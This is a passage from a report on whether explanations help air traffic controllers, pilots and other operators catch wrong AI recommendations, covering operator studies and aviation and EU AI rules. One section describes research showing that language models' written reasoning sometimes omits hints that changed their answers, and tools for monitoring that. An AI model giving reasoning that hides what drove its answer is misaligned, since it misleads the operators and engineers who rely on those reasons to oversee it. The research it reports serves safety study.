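Project Bluebird, run by the UK air traffic service NATS with the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, is developing agents that direct simulated traffic. *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, November 2026) is a preliminary study in which controllers thought aloud while watching two agents at work.

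Hawk follows rules and decides one instruction at a time. Falcon looks for the most efficient plan for each aircraft entering the airspace. It then finds the other aircraft that would get in the way, and the aircraft that affect those, and optimises all their plans together. For both agents, the display circled the "relevant" aircraft, meaning those that constrained the decision, and listed recent instructions. For Falcon, it also drew the complete plans as lines.

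The circles let controllers find misjudgements in Hawk's advice. Hawk had marked one aircraft as relevant because a faster one was following it, but the difference in speed was only 12 knots, which the controllers called "basically nothing". At that rate the follower gains one nautical mile every five minutes. The controllers could see that the advice was too cautious, and why. But they couldn't work out from the circles why Hawk kept another aircraft on an assigned heading when a competent controller would have let it resume its own navigation.

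Falcon's complete plans let controllers assess more, but also gave them more to take in. One controller said Falcon showed what it would do "with all of the other flights", which was "a lot to interpret". The difficulty comes partly from the solution itself. If Falcon turns one aircraft to make room for a second, which is avoiding a third, a controller looking only at the first may see no reason for the turn.

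Procter and colleagues also found that trust depended on the quality of the agents' work. Controllers who saw an agent repeatedly miss chances to act early became steadily more negative about it, even when its behaviour was safe. The paper reports quotations rather than counts, does not give the number of controllers, and has no comparison with a display that lacked the circles. Its evidence is still a more direct sign of checking than an acceptance rate, because the controllers identified particular faults and could sometimes trace them to a cause. However, their task was to watch and comment, which is easier than doing so while controlling traffic.

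Researchers often use a *saliency* display to explain agents that learn from data. It shows how strongly each input influenced the output. For a network that takes images as input, such as MAHALO's, this can be a heat map of the pixels that mattered most. For one that takes numbers, it could be a set of bars, with a long bar for the distance to aircraft B and a short one for its speed. MAHALO's researchers describe the heat maps but did not test them with their controllers.

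A long bar beside B's distance would show a controller that the agent was sensitive to that number, but not whether the agent had assessed B as too close or whether turning right was a sensible response. Controllers already think about which aircraft are in the way, so they can compare Hawk's circles directly with their own view of the traffic, but they have no similar view of how much a distance should weigh in a network's calculation. A saliency display may be more useful to an engineer, who could use it to discover that the network was responding to something irrelevant.

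### Controllers who preferred the bare answer

The ARTIMATION project compared unexplained advice with two explained versions. *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, by Hurter, Degas and colleagues, reports tests with 21 people, about half experienced controllers and half students near the end of their training. The advice came from a genetic algorithm, which generates many sets of flight paths, keeps mostly the best, and combines and alters them over many rounds.

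Participants watched 45 seconds of traffic, studied the advice for up to a minute, then drew the solution they would use. The simplest display showed only the proposed paths and instructions. The second added a heat map of the paths the algorithm had explored, with green for safe areas and red for conflicts. The third was a storyboard that showed the solution step by step, along with an alternative and the latest moment the controller could act.

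All 11 experts preferred the bare solution, mainly because they could understand it and decide faster. Six of the ten students also chose it, while three chose the heat map and one the storyboard. Overall, participants rated the bare solution significantly more acceptable than either explained version, and easier to understand than the storyboard. Trust did not differ significantly among the three.

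Familiarity may explain part of this, since the bare display resembled tools the experts already used. The heat map also covered other information on the radar screen, and the storyboard took too long to read. One of the experts' main objections was that the algorithm prioritized moving as few aircraft as possible, whereas they often share a detour among several so that no flight loses too much time. The displays did not answer this objection, because a map of safe areas does not show the algorithm's priorities.

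The heat map is a less independent check than the solution-space diagram, though the two look similar. The heat map shows only the paths the algorithm tried, so a good path it never tried would not appear in green. The diagram covers all available speeds and headings, regardless of what the algorithm tried.

Experts tended to assume their own solution was best and ask whether the tool's was better. Students gave the two equal weight, and several said that a mismatch made them doubt themselves. That could make students more vulnerable to wrong advice, but Hurter and colleagues do not report testing this. They recommend keeping explanations for training and for reviewing unexpected behaviour afterwards, when controllers have more time.

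### Taking over from a faulty system

The TAPAS project in Spain reached a similar conclusion about explanations and tested what happened when the system failed. *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain*, by Valle, Lema and colleagues, describes a system that looks for conflicts up to ten minutes ahead and ranks possible solutions. It learned from a year of flights controlled from Barcelona. For each conflict, a table showed the aircraft involved, the time remaining, the expected separation and a severity score.

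Controllers considered this much explanation enough. They wanted one recommended solution by default, with others available on request, and many said more explanation would not have changed their understanding in the short time available. They tended to accept a solution they disagreed with if it solved the conflict. They cared more about whether the system worked reliably than about the reasons for its advice.

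TAPAS also built a planning tool for the day before a flight, when staff have hours to prevent overcrowded airspace. The tool explained a neural network's decisions through a simpler model that had learned to imitate it, so the explanations were only as accurate as the imitation. Staff found them appropriate but too detailed for daily work. They said they already trusted a program that assigns delays without explaining them, because it solves the problem.

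In some of the conflict-resolution runs, the system carried out its own solutions and then malfunctioned. The controllers noticed every time and took over. This is encouraging, but Valle and colleagues attribute the controllers' success to their training and do not describe the malfunctions or give the number of runs. A system that stops resolving conflicts is much easier to notice than one that proposes a plausible turn with a small error. Controllers also worried that years of monitoring would weaken the skills they needed to take over. A European Commission article quotes the project's coordinator on "impressive user acceptance", which leaves out these doubts.

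By late 2026, tests with people had shown that controllers could criticise an agent's judgement when they saw which aircraft it had considered, and could take over after some failures. None of these projects had measured whether explanations helped controllers catch a larger share of unsafe proposals.

Controllers already use imperfect tools, and they learn when to doubt them mainly through experience. Procter and Rouncefield (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, observed two UK operations rooms and talked with 12 controllers. One said that at least half of the potential conflicts a tool displayed were never real, so controllers had to get good at "weeding out the spurious conflict alerts". Another considered a tool right about 90 percent of the time and had learned which situations called for caution. Colleagues on the same shift pass on this knowledge. It is useful as long as a tool's faults stay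 the same, but if developers retrain an agent, controllers may have to learn its faults again.

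## What lets an operator detect a wrong recommendation

A useful explanation helps operators reject wrong advice without making correct advice harder to accept. An explanation can increase trust and overall acceptance without doing this, so neither measure is enough to show that it is useful.

### The test in numbers

Suppose a planning tool makes 2,000 recommendations, of which 5 percent are wrong. With a plain display, the operator rejects 60 percent of the wrong ones and 5 percent of the right ones. The operator then accepts 1,845 recommendations, 40 of which are wrong. If a persuasive explanation leads the operator to reject only 20 percent of the wrong ones, the number of wrong recommendations accepted doubles to 80.

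| Situation | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice rejected | Share of accepted advice that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator accepts everything | 100 | 0 | 5.0% |
| Plain display | 40 | 95 | 2.2% |
| Persuasive explanation | 80 | 95 | 4.2% |
| Persuasive explanation that also wins over doubters of right advice | 80 | 19 | 4.1% |

The last row is the most misleading. If every rejection of wrong advice leads to a correct decision, the operator decides correctly 95.1 percent of the time, up from 93.3 percent with the plain display, despite accepting twice as many wrong recommendations. A trial that measured only overall accuracy would show this as an improvement.

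With the explanation, operators reject 76 fewer right recommendations but accept 40 more wrong ones, so it does more harm than good if accepting a wrong recommendation is over 1.9 times as bad as rejecting a right one. In air traffic control, accepting a wrong one is usually much worse, because a controller who rejects a safe turn can pick another, while accepting an unsafe turn may bring two aircraft too close together.

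The operator also needs enough time to do the check. If it takes 40 seconds, and the operator has that long in only half of cases and accepts the advice unchecked in the rest, the detection rate falls from 60 to 30 percent. A pilot who has to start responding to a TCAS advisory within five seconds cannot use this check.

### Checking has to be easier than solving

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let a person verify the answer. Its main example is a maze. Finding a way through can take a long search, but anyone can follow a highlighted route and see whether it crosses a wall. A person told only that the maze has a solution must solve the maze, trust the software or ignore it.

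Unlike the route, most explanations in published experiments list the factors that most influenced a prediction, which describes how the software reached its answer but doesn't show whether the answer is right. Fok and Weld compiled results for 29 tasks and looked for cases where people with explained advice outperformed both unaided people and the AI alone. This happened in all five tasks where they judged that the explanation allowed verification. It also happened in three others, but there people needed only the AI's answer and its confidence. Fok and Weld sorted the explanations themselves after the results were published, so their table illustrates the theory but is a weak test of it.

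Verification can also be one-sided, because seeing that a route through a maze crosses a wall rules out that route but doesn't show whether a good one exists. And many recommendations are for the best option, not just one that works. Fok and Weld imagine a maze with three exits, where the software has to name the nearest. A route to that exit doesn't show that it is the nearest, but they predict that showing the shortest routes to all three would. Similarly, evidence that an aircraft can land safely at one airport doesn't show that it should divert there instead of somewhere else.

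### Reviews, meals and mazes

If Fok and Weld are right, an explanation that doesn't make a recommendation easier to check should mostly make people agree with it more. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) found roughly this pattern. The study had 1,626 online workers classify beer or book reviews as positive or negative, or answer logic questions from the US law school admission test. The AI was about as accurate as the workers, so each could potentially correct the other's mistakes.

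On the beer reviews, unaided workers scored 82 percent and the AI scored 84 percent. Workers who saw the AI's answer and its confidence scored 89 percent, and those who also saw the words behind the answer highlighted scored 88 percent. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, highlights or written reasons raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. On the book reviews, however, highlights raised accuracy by about 5 points when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes there were so obvious that workers learned to ignore it.

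In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in photographs of meals and choose a substitute for it. A simulated AI failed to recognise that ingredient a quarter of the time. On those meals, people working without the AI found the ingredient 49 percent of the time, while those given the AI's advice with an explanation found it only 8 percent of the time.

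The explanation listed the ingredients the AI had recognised and the carbohydrates each substitute would save. A person could have caught the error by comparing the list with the photograph, but only if they noticed that something was missing. The pilots sent to Hanover similarly had to think of traffic that the aid left out.

Buçinca and colleagues also tried *cognitive forcing*, which makes people think before they use the advice. Participants had to decide first, wait 30 seconds, or click to see the advice. On meals where the AI gave bad advice, these measures raised the share of answers that identified the right ingredient from 8 to 27 percent and cut overreliance from 64 to 48 percent, but people with no AI still did much better. Across all meals, cognitive forcing and ordinary explanations led to about the same accuracy, and both were better than having no AI.

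*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces cognitive forcing to medicine and aviation, where checklists serve a similar purpose, and reports that people often find the most effective versions frustrating. A milder version withholds part of the explanation so that the person has to complete the reasoning. De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025) found that this reduced overreliance both when people looked for shortest paths and when they corrected text.

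*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) provides the best direct evidence for Fok and Weld's argument. Participants had to find which of four exits to a maze was the true one, with help from an AI that was right 80 percent of the time. Highlighting the AI's route reduced overreliance in mazes of 50 by 50 squares, but made no clear difference in smaller ones, where people could more easily work out the answer themselves. Giving the same route as a written list of steps ("left, up, right") worked no better than giving no explanation, and the list was much harder to check against the maze than the highlighted route.

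In a further version, the highlighting turned blue after the route crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong answer. This shows that people will reject advice when they can see it is wrong. The color change is less useful as a design, because software that can detect its own route crossing a wall shouldn't recommend that route. Every wrong route in these experiments crossed a wall, so the explanation always contained visible proof of the error. But a diversion planner that lacks a fact can produce an explanation with no visible flaw.

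### Newer experiments with language models

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, repeated the test with written explanations from a recent language model. They asked 240 people whether used-car prices were reasonable. The AI judged each car from its photographs and specifications, and its overall verdict was right 75 percent of the time. Some participants saw only that verdict, while others also saw one verdict based on the photographs and another based on the specifications. Half of each group got explanations.

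| Display | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 69.9% | 40.0% |
| With explanations | 74.6% | 37.7% |
| Overall verdict only | 69.8% | 41.9% |
| With separate verdicts | 74.7% | 35.8% |

Explanations made participants more likely to accept right advice but did not significantly affect how often they rejected wrong advice. The separate verdicts made participants significantly worse at rejecting wrong advice. Participants treated agreement between the two verdicts as proof, but did not use disagreement as a warning.

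The researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was equally accurate whether its two verdicts agreed or not. In a real system, agreement between independent sources is often good evidence, so the result doesn't mean designers should hide it. But both verdicts here came from the same model, and an operator needs to know whether two matching indications are independent. On Lion Air 610, the controller's altitude reading could not show which cockpit display was right, because it came from the aircraft itself.

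The share of accepted advice that was wrong was 21.7 percent both with the plainest display and with the one that combined explanations and separate verdicts. But people accepted more advice with the combined display, so cases where they accepted wrong advice rose from 14.1 to 16.1 percent of all decisions.

Judging each piece of advice can lead to worse decisions than accepting all of it. Participants rejected right advice about twice as often as wrong advice, and even the best group was correct only 67 percent of the time, less often than if they had accepted everything. Fok and Weld therefore prefer to call reliance appropriate when the adviser is *expected* to outperform the person, whatever happens in a single case. That definition is sensible for pricing cars, but less persuasive when a rare error can kill people and the operator knows something the system doesn't.

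Persuasive writing has a similar effect. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people received a language model's predictions about students' results or adults' incomes. Adding a neutral written explanation made them rely on the predictions more but did not improve their accuracy, and much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. The most persuasive explanations also slowed people down, even though timing began only after the full text had appeared. Such explanations would delay an operator under time pressure without improving accuracy.

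*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, describes an experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues in which explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Overreliance was lower when answers cited sources or when a wrong explanation visibly contradicted itself, which fits the idea that making answers easier to check reduces overreliance. The review also covers a 400-person trial that tested a standing disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and answers that only implied the conclusion. Each reduced overreliance in some versions, but they generally did not improve the balance between accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice.

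A way to check advice is not enough if people use it badly. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87 percent of participants used at least one fact-checking tool, but some still relied too much on a chatbot, and some checked its answer by asking the same chatbot.

Most of these participants were members of the public doing unfamiliar tasks, and a trained pilot or controller has far more knowledge to check advice against. But expertise did not protect most of the pilots who saw only recommendations in the Hanover experiment, so the results may also apply to experts.

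### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

An explanation is *faithful* if it gives the reasons that produced the output. A planner that multiplies a few ratings can display the figures it used, but a language model generates its explanation as text, with no guarantee that the text matches the computation behind the answer.

To check whether an AI model's explanation reflects how it reached its answer, researchers mainly study its *chain of thought*, the steps it writes out before answering. One test adds a hint to the question, such as a claim that an expert favours option B. If the hint changes the answer but the written reasoning never mentions it, the reasoning has left out a cause of the answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes early work in which such hints systematically influenced models that did not mention them. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026)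 lists other tests, such as inserting a mistake into the reasoning. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have used those steps.

Newer models trained specifically on reasoning seem to describe their reasoning more faithfully. *Lie to Me* cites a comparison in which three of them were substantially more faithful than ordinary models, although the test used only one kind of hint. It also distinguishes faithfulness from *monitorability*, which is how well an observer can follow what the model is doing. A model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor if it omits a key factor. The evaluator METR takes a more favourable view. According to the title of its 2025 post, cited in *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), such reasoning may be highly informative despite "unfaithfulness".

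These positions are compatible. Written reasoning can reveal a good deal about what a model considered, but an operator can't conclude that a factor missing from it had no influence.

*Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) describes a way to test an assistant's stated reasons by changing the facts they cite. Suppose an assistant recommends Berlin and says Hanover's short runway was the decisive reason. An engineer changes only the runway's length in the data, making it longer, and asks again. If the assistant still recommends Berlin, the runway was not decisive. A pilot has no time for this during a diversion, but engineers can run thousands of such tests in advance.

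Another approach is to examine the model's internal computation. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, trace how this computation develops and train a classifier to recognise unfaithful reasoning, meaning stated reasoning that doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. Such a classifier could warn operators about unfaithful explanations, but they would then have to decide how far to trust the warning.

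Fok and Weld argue that for a single decision, faithfulness (whether the stated reasons are the ones that produced the recommendation) matters less than whether the operator can verify the answer. If an assistant gives "Hanover is full" as a reason and the pilot confirms it by radio, it doesn't matter whether that fact drove the recommendation. Faithfulness matters more over many decisions, because unfaithful reasons would mislead both operators, who learn partly from a tool's reasons when to doubt it, and engineers, who use those reasons to find faults.

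Fluent explanations make advice seem more credible, as *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out, and users without a checking procedure have little means of judging that advice. A fluent assistant therefore needs more checking than it seems to need. An operator should check each reason it gives against the aircraft, the weather report or another person.

### Better models can be harder to check

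Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, propose a score for how well an explanation helps a reader judge an answer. They divide answers into right and wrong, then divide each group by whether a reader judged the answer correctly before seeing the explanation. The score is the share of correct judgments after readers see the explanation, averaged across the four groups. A reader who accepts every answer gets 100 percent in two groups and 0 percent in the other two, which averages to 50 percent, the same as guessing.

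Across seven models from 2025 or earlier, the more accurate ones tended to score lower, mainly because their wrong answers were harder to spot. Training one small model on people's preferences made its wrong answers on school arithmetic even harder to spot. Before that training, readers used the model's explanations to catch 72 percent of the wrong answers that had fooled them at first. Afterwards, they caught 60 percent.

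Most of these readers were language models. In a check on harder mathematics, 19 students judged 83.6 percent of answers correctly without the explanation and 80.9 percent with it. The check is enough to show that explanations don't automatically help, but it is too small to measure the effect precisely.

Two methods that added outside information improved the score more reliably than clearer wording did. For mathematics, Zhu and colleagues compared the answer with other attempts at the same problem and pointed out contradictions. For factual questions, a stronger model checked each claim and marked the doubtful ones. By the same reasoning, an operator in a cockpit or control room gains more from a second source of information than from a better-written account of the first.

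### Features that could support a check

The table lists six things a display could show alongside its advice or actions. Most of the entries are judgments, because nobody has tried these displays in the accidents concerned.

| Feature | Where it would have exposed the fault | Where it would not |
|---|---|---|
| Input values, with their source and validity | Turkish 1951, where the two radio altimeters disagreed | Cairns, where the computer itself misplaced the track |
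| Factors the system leaves out | Hanover, where the aid ignored traffic | The drone that mistook an object for a person |
| The constraint that decided the matter | Project Bluebird's Hawk, which gave too much weight to a 12-knot speed difference | The Western Australian vehicle task, where the program had missed the rain |
| Why the operator's own option lost | NASA's 2014 planner test, where the planner did not know a passenger was ill | Hanover, for a pilot who already had Hanover in mind |
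| Calibrated confidence | McGuirl and Sarter's icing study, where low-confidence advice was usually wrong | The drone that was highly confident about mist that wasn't there |
| A preview of the next action | The MD-88 overshoot, where the autopilot was no longer going to level off | Comair 3272, where the autopilot was going to keep holding the turn as ice built up |

Input values are most useful when shown beside an independent reading of the same quantity, such as the one from the 737 MAX's second angle-of-attack vane. A "valid" label adds little if the system has not detected the fault.

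Listing what a system leaves out makes the omissions visible to the operator. The list has to be specific, since a general statement of the aid's limits was not enough at Hanover. The valve light at Three Mile Island, for example, could have been labeled "close signal sent, position not measured". But designers can list only the omissions they have thought of.

If a recommendation includes the constraint that determined it, the operator can save time by checking one fact instead of twenty. This check catches an error only if the error is in that fact.

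Comparing the system's recommendation with the operator's own choice puts into practice Fok and Weld's routes to all three exits. The comparison can reveal something that the system or the operator has ignored. It requires the operator to form a view first, which cognitive forcing encourages. Bansal and colleagues tested a simpler version by explaining the AI's second choice as well as its first. In their pilot study, this made people less likely to follow wrong answers, but in the main experiment it did not significantly improve overall accuracy.

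A confidence label is *calibrated* if advice labeled 80 percent is right 80 percent of the time. Such labels are hard to produce and to read. Zhu and colleagues found that making only a model's least confident answers sound uncertain was seldom better than making all its answers sound uncertain, because the models' confidence was often a poor guide to whether they were wrong. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) showed nurses and shift planners forecasts with ranges meant to contain the true value 95 percent of the time. Participants often misread the ranges and became less confident in their decisions.

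A preview is the quickest of the six to check, because the operator only has to compare what the system is about to do with what should happen. It can also reveal a difference that the operator would otherwise miss. In MAHALO, some controllers widened the planned gap between aircraft when the display stated how far apart they would pass. But a preview only helps if the operator is paying attention to it at the right moment. The Cairns crew had seen the flight director commanding a right turn, but the first officer still engaged the autopilot, which flew the turn.

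## What aviation and AI rules require operators to be told

Regulators required cockpit equipment to be understandable well before they turned to machine learning. For large transport aircraft, the main US rules are section 25.1302, which covers equipment the crew use, and section 25.1322, which covers alerts. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has closely matching rules.

### Predictable equipment and readable alerts

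Section 25.1302 covers installed equipment that pilots use from their seats. The current text, in eCFR's *Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew*, requires the equipment to behave in a way that is "predictable and unambiguous" and lets the crew intervene. Where safety depends on it, pilots must be able to see how their actions have affected the aircraft. "To the extent practicable", the equipment must also help them manage errors that a designer can reasonably expect. This last requirement does not cover errors caused by poor manual flying, malice, recklessness or acting under threat.

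The autopilot in the MD-88 overshoot would be hard to defend under this rule, because turning one wheel cancelled a level-off and the only indication was a blank window. But the rule assumes a qualified and trained crew. In the 2013 notice that introduced it, *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew*, the FAA declined to make designers compensate for gaps in training. A manufacturer could therefore argue that a fully trained pilot would have known what the wheel did.

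The notice gives one example directly about reliance. A crew who ignore a valid alert because they take it for a nuisance have made an error of underreliance, which the design must help them manage. By the same reasoning, a crew who accept a wrong recommendation have also made an error that a designer could expect.

The pilots' union ALPA wanted the rule to favour designs that keep crews actively involved. The FAA refused to require this for all equipment because it could add a lot of work, but agreed that a design should let the crew detect failures and decide in time whether to step in.

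The FAA's *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022) sorts alerts by urgency into warnings, cautions and advisories. It requires alerts to give the crew the information they need to identify the problem and decide what to do, and to stay intelligible when several appear together. Designers must also minimise the effects of false and nuisance alerts.

The usual evidence of compliance is weak. According to a 2013 human factors guide from the U.S. Department of Transportation, manufacturers typically show compliance by describing each warning, caution and advisory light, though they may also have to demonstrate likely combinations of alerts. A description cannot show whether a crew would find the cause of a fault while a stick shaker is running and their airspeed readings disagree.

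### Why older designs escaped

The FAA's version of 25.1302 took effect on 2 July 2013, seven years after Europe's. The new alert rule took effect on 3 January 2011. It replaced a rule that had not changed since 1977, according to the FAA's *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010).

Manufacturers seeking approval for a new design have to meet the rules in force when they apply. Those changing an approved design follow section 21.101, which excuses them from newer rules in four cases:

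- The change is not significant.
- The change does not affect the part of the aircraft concerned.
- Compliance would not contribute materially to safety.
- Compliance would be impractical, meaning that its cost would be out of proportion to the safety benefit.

These exceptions apply widely. The avionics maker Garmin told the FAA that manufacturers had certified very few entirely new designs since 2006, and that most projects changed existing ones. The 737 MAX, which the FAA approved as a modification of a 1960s aircraft, did not have to meet all of the 2011 alert rule. Some leniency may make flying safer, since pilots who move between versions of an aircraft benefit from similar cockpits, but it also preserves old faults.

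Portable equipment can also fall outside section 25.1302. In 2013 the FAA treated two of its three classes of electronic flight bag, the computers that replace pilots' paper charts and manuals, as outside the aircraft's design, so the section did not cover them even when their information conflicted with the installed instruments. Software on these devices that advised pilots on diversions would also have been exempt.

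### The US law after the 737 MAX

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020 in response to the 737 MAX accidents. Manufacturers must now give the FAA the design details, intended functions and failure modes of any system that can change the flight path or airspeed without a command from the crew. They must provide the same information for autopilots and autothrottles, including their mode annunciations. Flight manuals must describe the systems that act without a command and explain what to do when one fails, so a manufacturer could no longer leave a system like MCAS out of the manual.

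The act also directed the FAA to require safety assessments of significant design changes to use realistic pilot response times, and to require manufacturers to hand over the data and assumptions behind them.

The act has been implemented piecemeal. In 2024 the FAA required manufacturers to run safety management systems, as the act ordered, and revised its general rule on system safety assessments. The act also set a December 2022 deadline for certifying aircraft without a modern alerting system, but Congress lifted it for the last two versions of the 737 MAX. In return, Boeing must add another source of angle-of-attack data and a way to silence a false stall warning.

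On Lion Air 610, the captain reacted quickly but not in the way Boeing had assumed, so using realistic response times in a safety assessment would not have been enough. An assessment also needs evidence about what pilots will think is happening.

### What EASA wants explained

Engineers cannot fully specify in advance how a program that learns from data will behave, so it is harder to show that its behavior is "predictable and unambiguous". The second issue of EASA's concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, sorts systems by how much they decide. The examples below are EASA's, except the level 1 example, which is an illustration.

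| Level | Who does what | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1A and 1B: assistance | The system informs or advises, and the person decides and acts | A diversion adviser |
| 2A: cooperation | The system can decide and act within a fixed division of tasks, under the person's full oversight | Resolving air traffic conflicts |
| 2B: collaboration | The person and the system work towards a shared goal and can redivide the tasks as they go | A virtual copilot for a single pilot |
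| 3A: supervised autonomy | The system decides and acts, and a person overrides it only when needed | One person on the ground managing several drones |
| 3B: full autonomy | The system decides and acts with nobody supervising | A fully autonomous flight |

EASA defines explainability as the capability to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" about how a system produces its results, with appropriate detail and timing. Engineers, certifiers and accident investigators need to know how the model works internally. Pilots and controllers need *operational explainability*, or information suited to their task. This could include the system's goal, the facts it considered, the sources of its data, the weight it gave each factor, and any trade-off between risk and cost.

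Operators receive some of the explanation before the flight, in training. During the flight, the system should inform the crew before it does anything that affects the operation, such as lowering the landing gear. When time is very short, it can explain afterwards. Operators should also be able to ask for more detail.

One of EASA's objectives is that the person receiving an explanation should be able to use it to "assess the appropriateness of the decision", which is close to the test of a useful explanation. The paper's table of reasons for explainability fits that aim less well. It lists finding the model's errors as a need of engineers and investigators. For operators, it lists building trust, anticipating the system's behaviour and understanding its actions.

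The paper also suggests that operators who trust the system may accept less detail, while those with low trust may ask for more so that they can build trust and accept the decision. If a designer followed this, the operators most likely to accept a wrong recommendation would get the least information for checking it.

Besides relying on explanations, EASA will at first accept learned components only outside the most safety-critical categories, and its guidance covers only models that stop learning before approval.

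### From guidance to a proposed rule

EASA is turning this guidance into regulation in two steps. On 10 November 2025 it published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, with general specifications for trustworthy AI. According to Bailey (2025), in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply these specifications to each area of aviation. EASA intends to amend several rules, including those on aircrew, controllers' licences and air traffic services.

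The consultation closed in February 2026. Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* lists the FAA, Boeing, Thales and Amazon among the members of the group that helped write the proposal. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* calls the proposal the first comprehensive attempt at a regulatory framework for AI across all sectors of aviation.

In June 2026, EASA released a draft third issue of the concept paper. According to EASA (2026), it extends the guidance to level 3 and to more techniques, including reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. The comment period closed on 12 August.

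The specifications were still a proposal in September 2026, when EASA (2026) outlined its approach for a conference of Asian and Pacific regulators. EASA warns that operators may trust a system too much or too little, and that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggests that regulators ask whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal operations. The roles expected of London's dispatchers in 1992 and the crew of Lion Air 610 were unrealistic in those conditions.

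### Tool or teammate

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) focuses on showing that a system is safe, starting with lower-risk uses and building on existing aviation standards. It distinguishes *learned* AI, which no longer changes, from *learning* AI, which keeps changing in service. It also advises against describing AI as if it were a person, because responsibility stays with the people who build and use it.

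The two agencies differ more in wording than in position. EASA writes about human-AI teaming, but it also avoids saying that a machine has situation awareness and uses the term "situation representation" instead. The practical difference is that EASA has set out in detail what a system should explain to its operator.

Developers have found parts of EASA's scheme hard to apply. Van Droogenbroeck, Rankova and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming*, report on a 25-minute workshop with 20 people from JARVIS, an EU-funded project building digital assistants for cockpits, air traffic control and airports. Participants questioned whether levels 2A and 2B were enough to describe teaming. The paper swaps the names of the two levels at one point, which also suggests that the scheme is hard to apply. Participants also wanted to know how to test and validate the joint performance of a person and an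 AI system. They regarded their current products as "a clever tool delivering information", and one asked whether they wanted a teammate at all or just a smart system.

The workshop's discussion groups raised trust 11 times and error management, including what to do when the system is wrong, five times. They were competing for a badge by listing as many challenges as they could, so these counts mostly reflect which concerns came to mind quickly.

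### Emergency calls under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers dispatch centres more directly than aircraft. It classes AI as high-risk if it is intended to evaluate and classify emergency calls, dispatch police, firefighters or medical help, prioritise calls for them, or triage emergency patients. Copenhagen's cardiac arrest program would probably qualify, although a dispatcher made the final decision. The Act exempts some systems that do not materially influence a decision, but the exemption is very unlikely to cover an alert meant to change the response.

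Article 14, on human oversight, requires suppliers to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can do the following, as far as is appropriate:

- understand its capacities and limitations, and detect anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- intervene or stop the system

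Other articles require suppliers to give users instructions that state the system's accuracy and known risks. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. Those logs would give an investigator some of the evidence that emergency services have often lacked.

London's managers had left their dispatchers no way to send a different ambulance. Article 14 of the EU AI Act would prohibit that arrangement for a high-risk AI system, but a program that only follows rules written by people generally does not count as AI under the Act. The Act would also not address faults that can occur in ordinary software, such as the missing outline in the Kenneth Fire alert.

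These duties were due to start in August 2026. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as emergency dispatch, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers. Much like older aircraft, systems already on the market are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. Those meant for public authorities, however, have a separate, later deadline.

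Article 108 amends the EU's main aviation law so that the authorities who write aviation rules must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account. Those requirements will therefore reach pilots and controllers mainly through aviation rules. EASA presents its 2025 proposal as a response to the requirements. Waller's slides, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, show that the agency has moved overreliance from its ethics objectives to its human factors objectives. It fits better there because engineers can test for overreliance in a simulator.

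### Whether any rule tests for wrong advice

None of these legal texts sets a minimum share of wrong recommendations that operators must catch. Section 25.1302 requires help with managing errors but doesn't require a measured result. EASA's ten objectives on operational explainability include giving operators an explanation they can use to judge a decision, but they don't include a trial in which operators have to judge bad decisions. Article 14 requires that people be able to detect anomalies and be aware of overreliance. A supplier might try to meet the awareness requirement with a paragraph in the manual, but a general warning like that was not enough in the Hanover experiment.

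A regulator could set a numerical requirement. Suppose it wanted 95 percent confidence that pilots accept less than 10 percent of the wrong recommendations in a defined set. If the trials are independent:

*chance of no mistakes* = (1 − *share of wrong advice accepted*)^*number of trials*

If pilots accepted 10 percent of planted errors, the chance of 29 trials without a mistake would be 0.9^29, or 4.7 percent. A manufacturer could therefore pass with 29 trials and no mistakes. To show that pilots accept less than 1 percent, it would need 299 trials without a mistake. Each trial would probably need a different pilot, because someone who has just caught one planted error will be looking for the next. The regulator would also have to limit how often pilots reject correct advice, because otherwise a pilot who rejected everything would pass.

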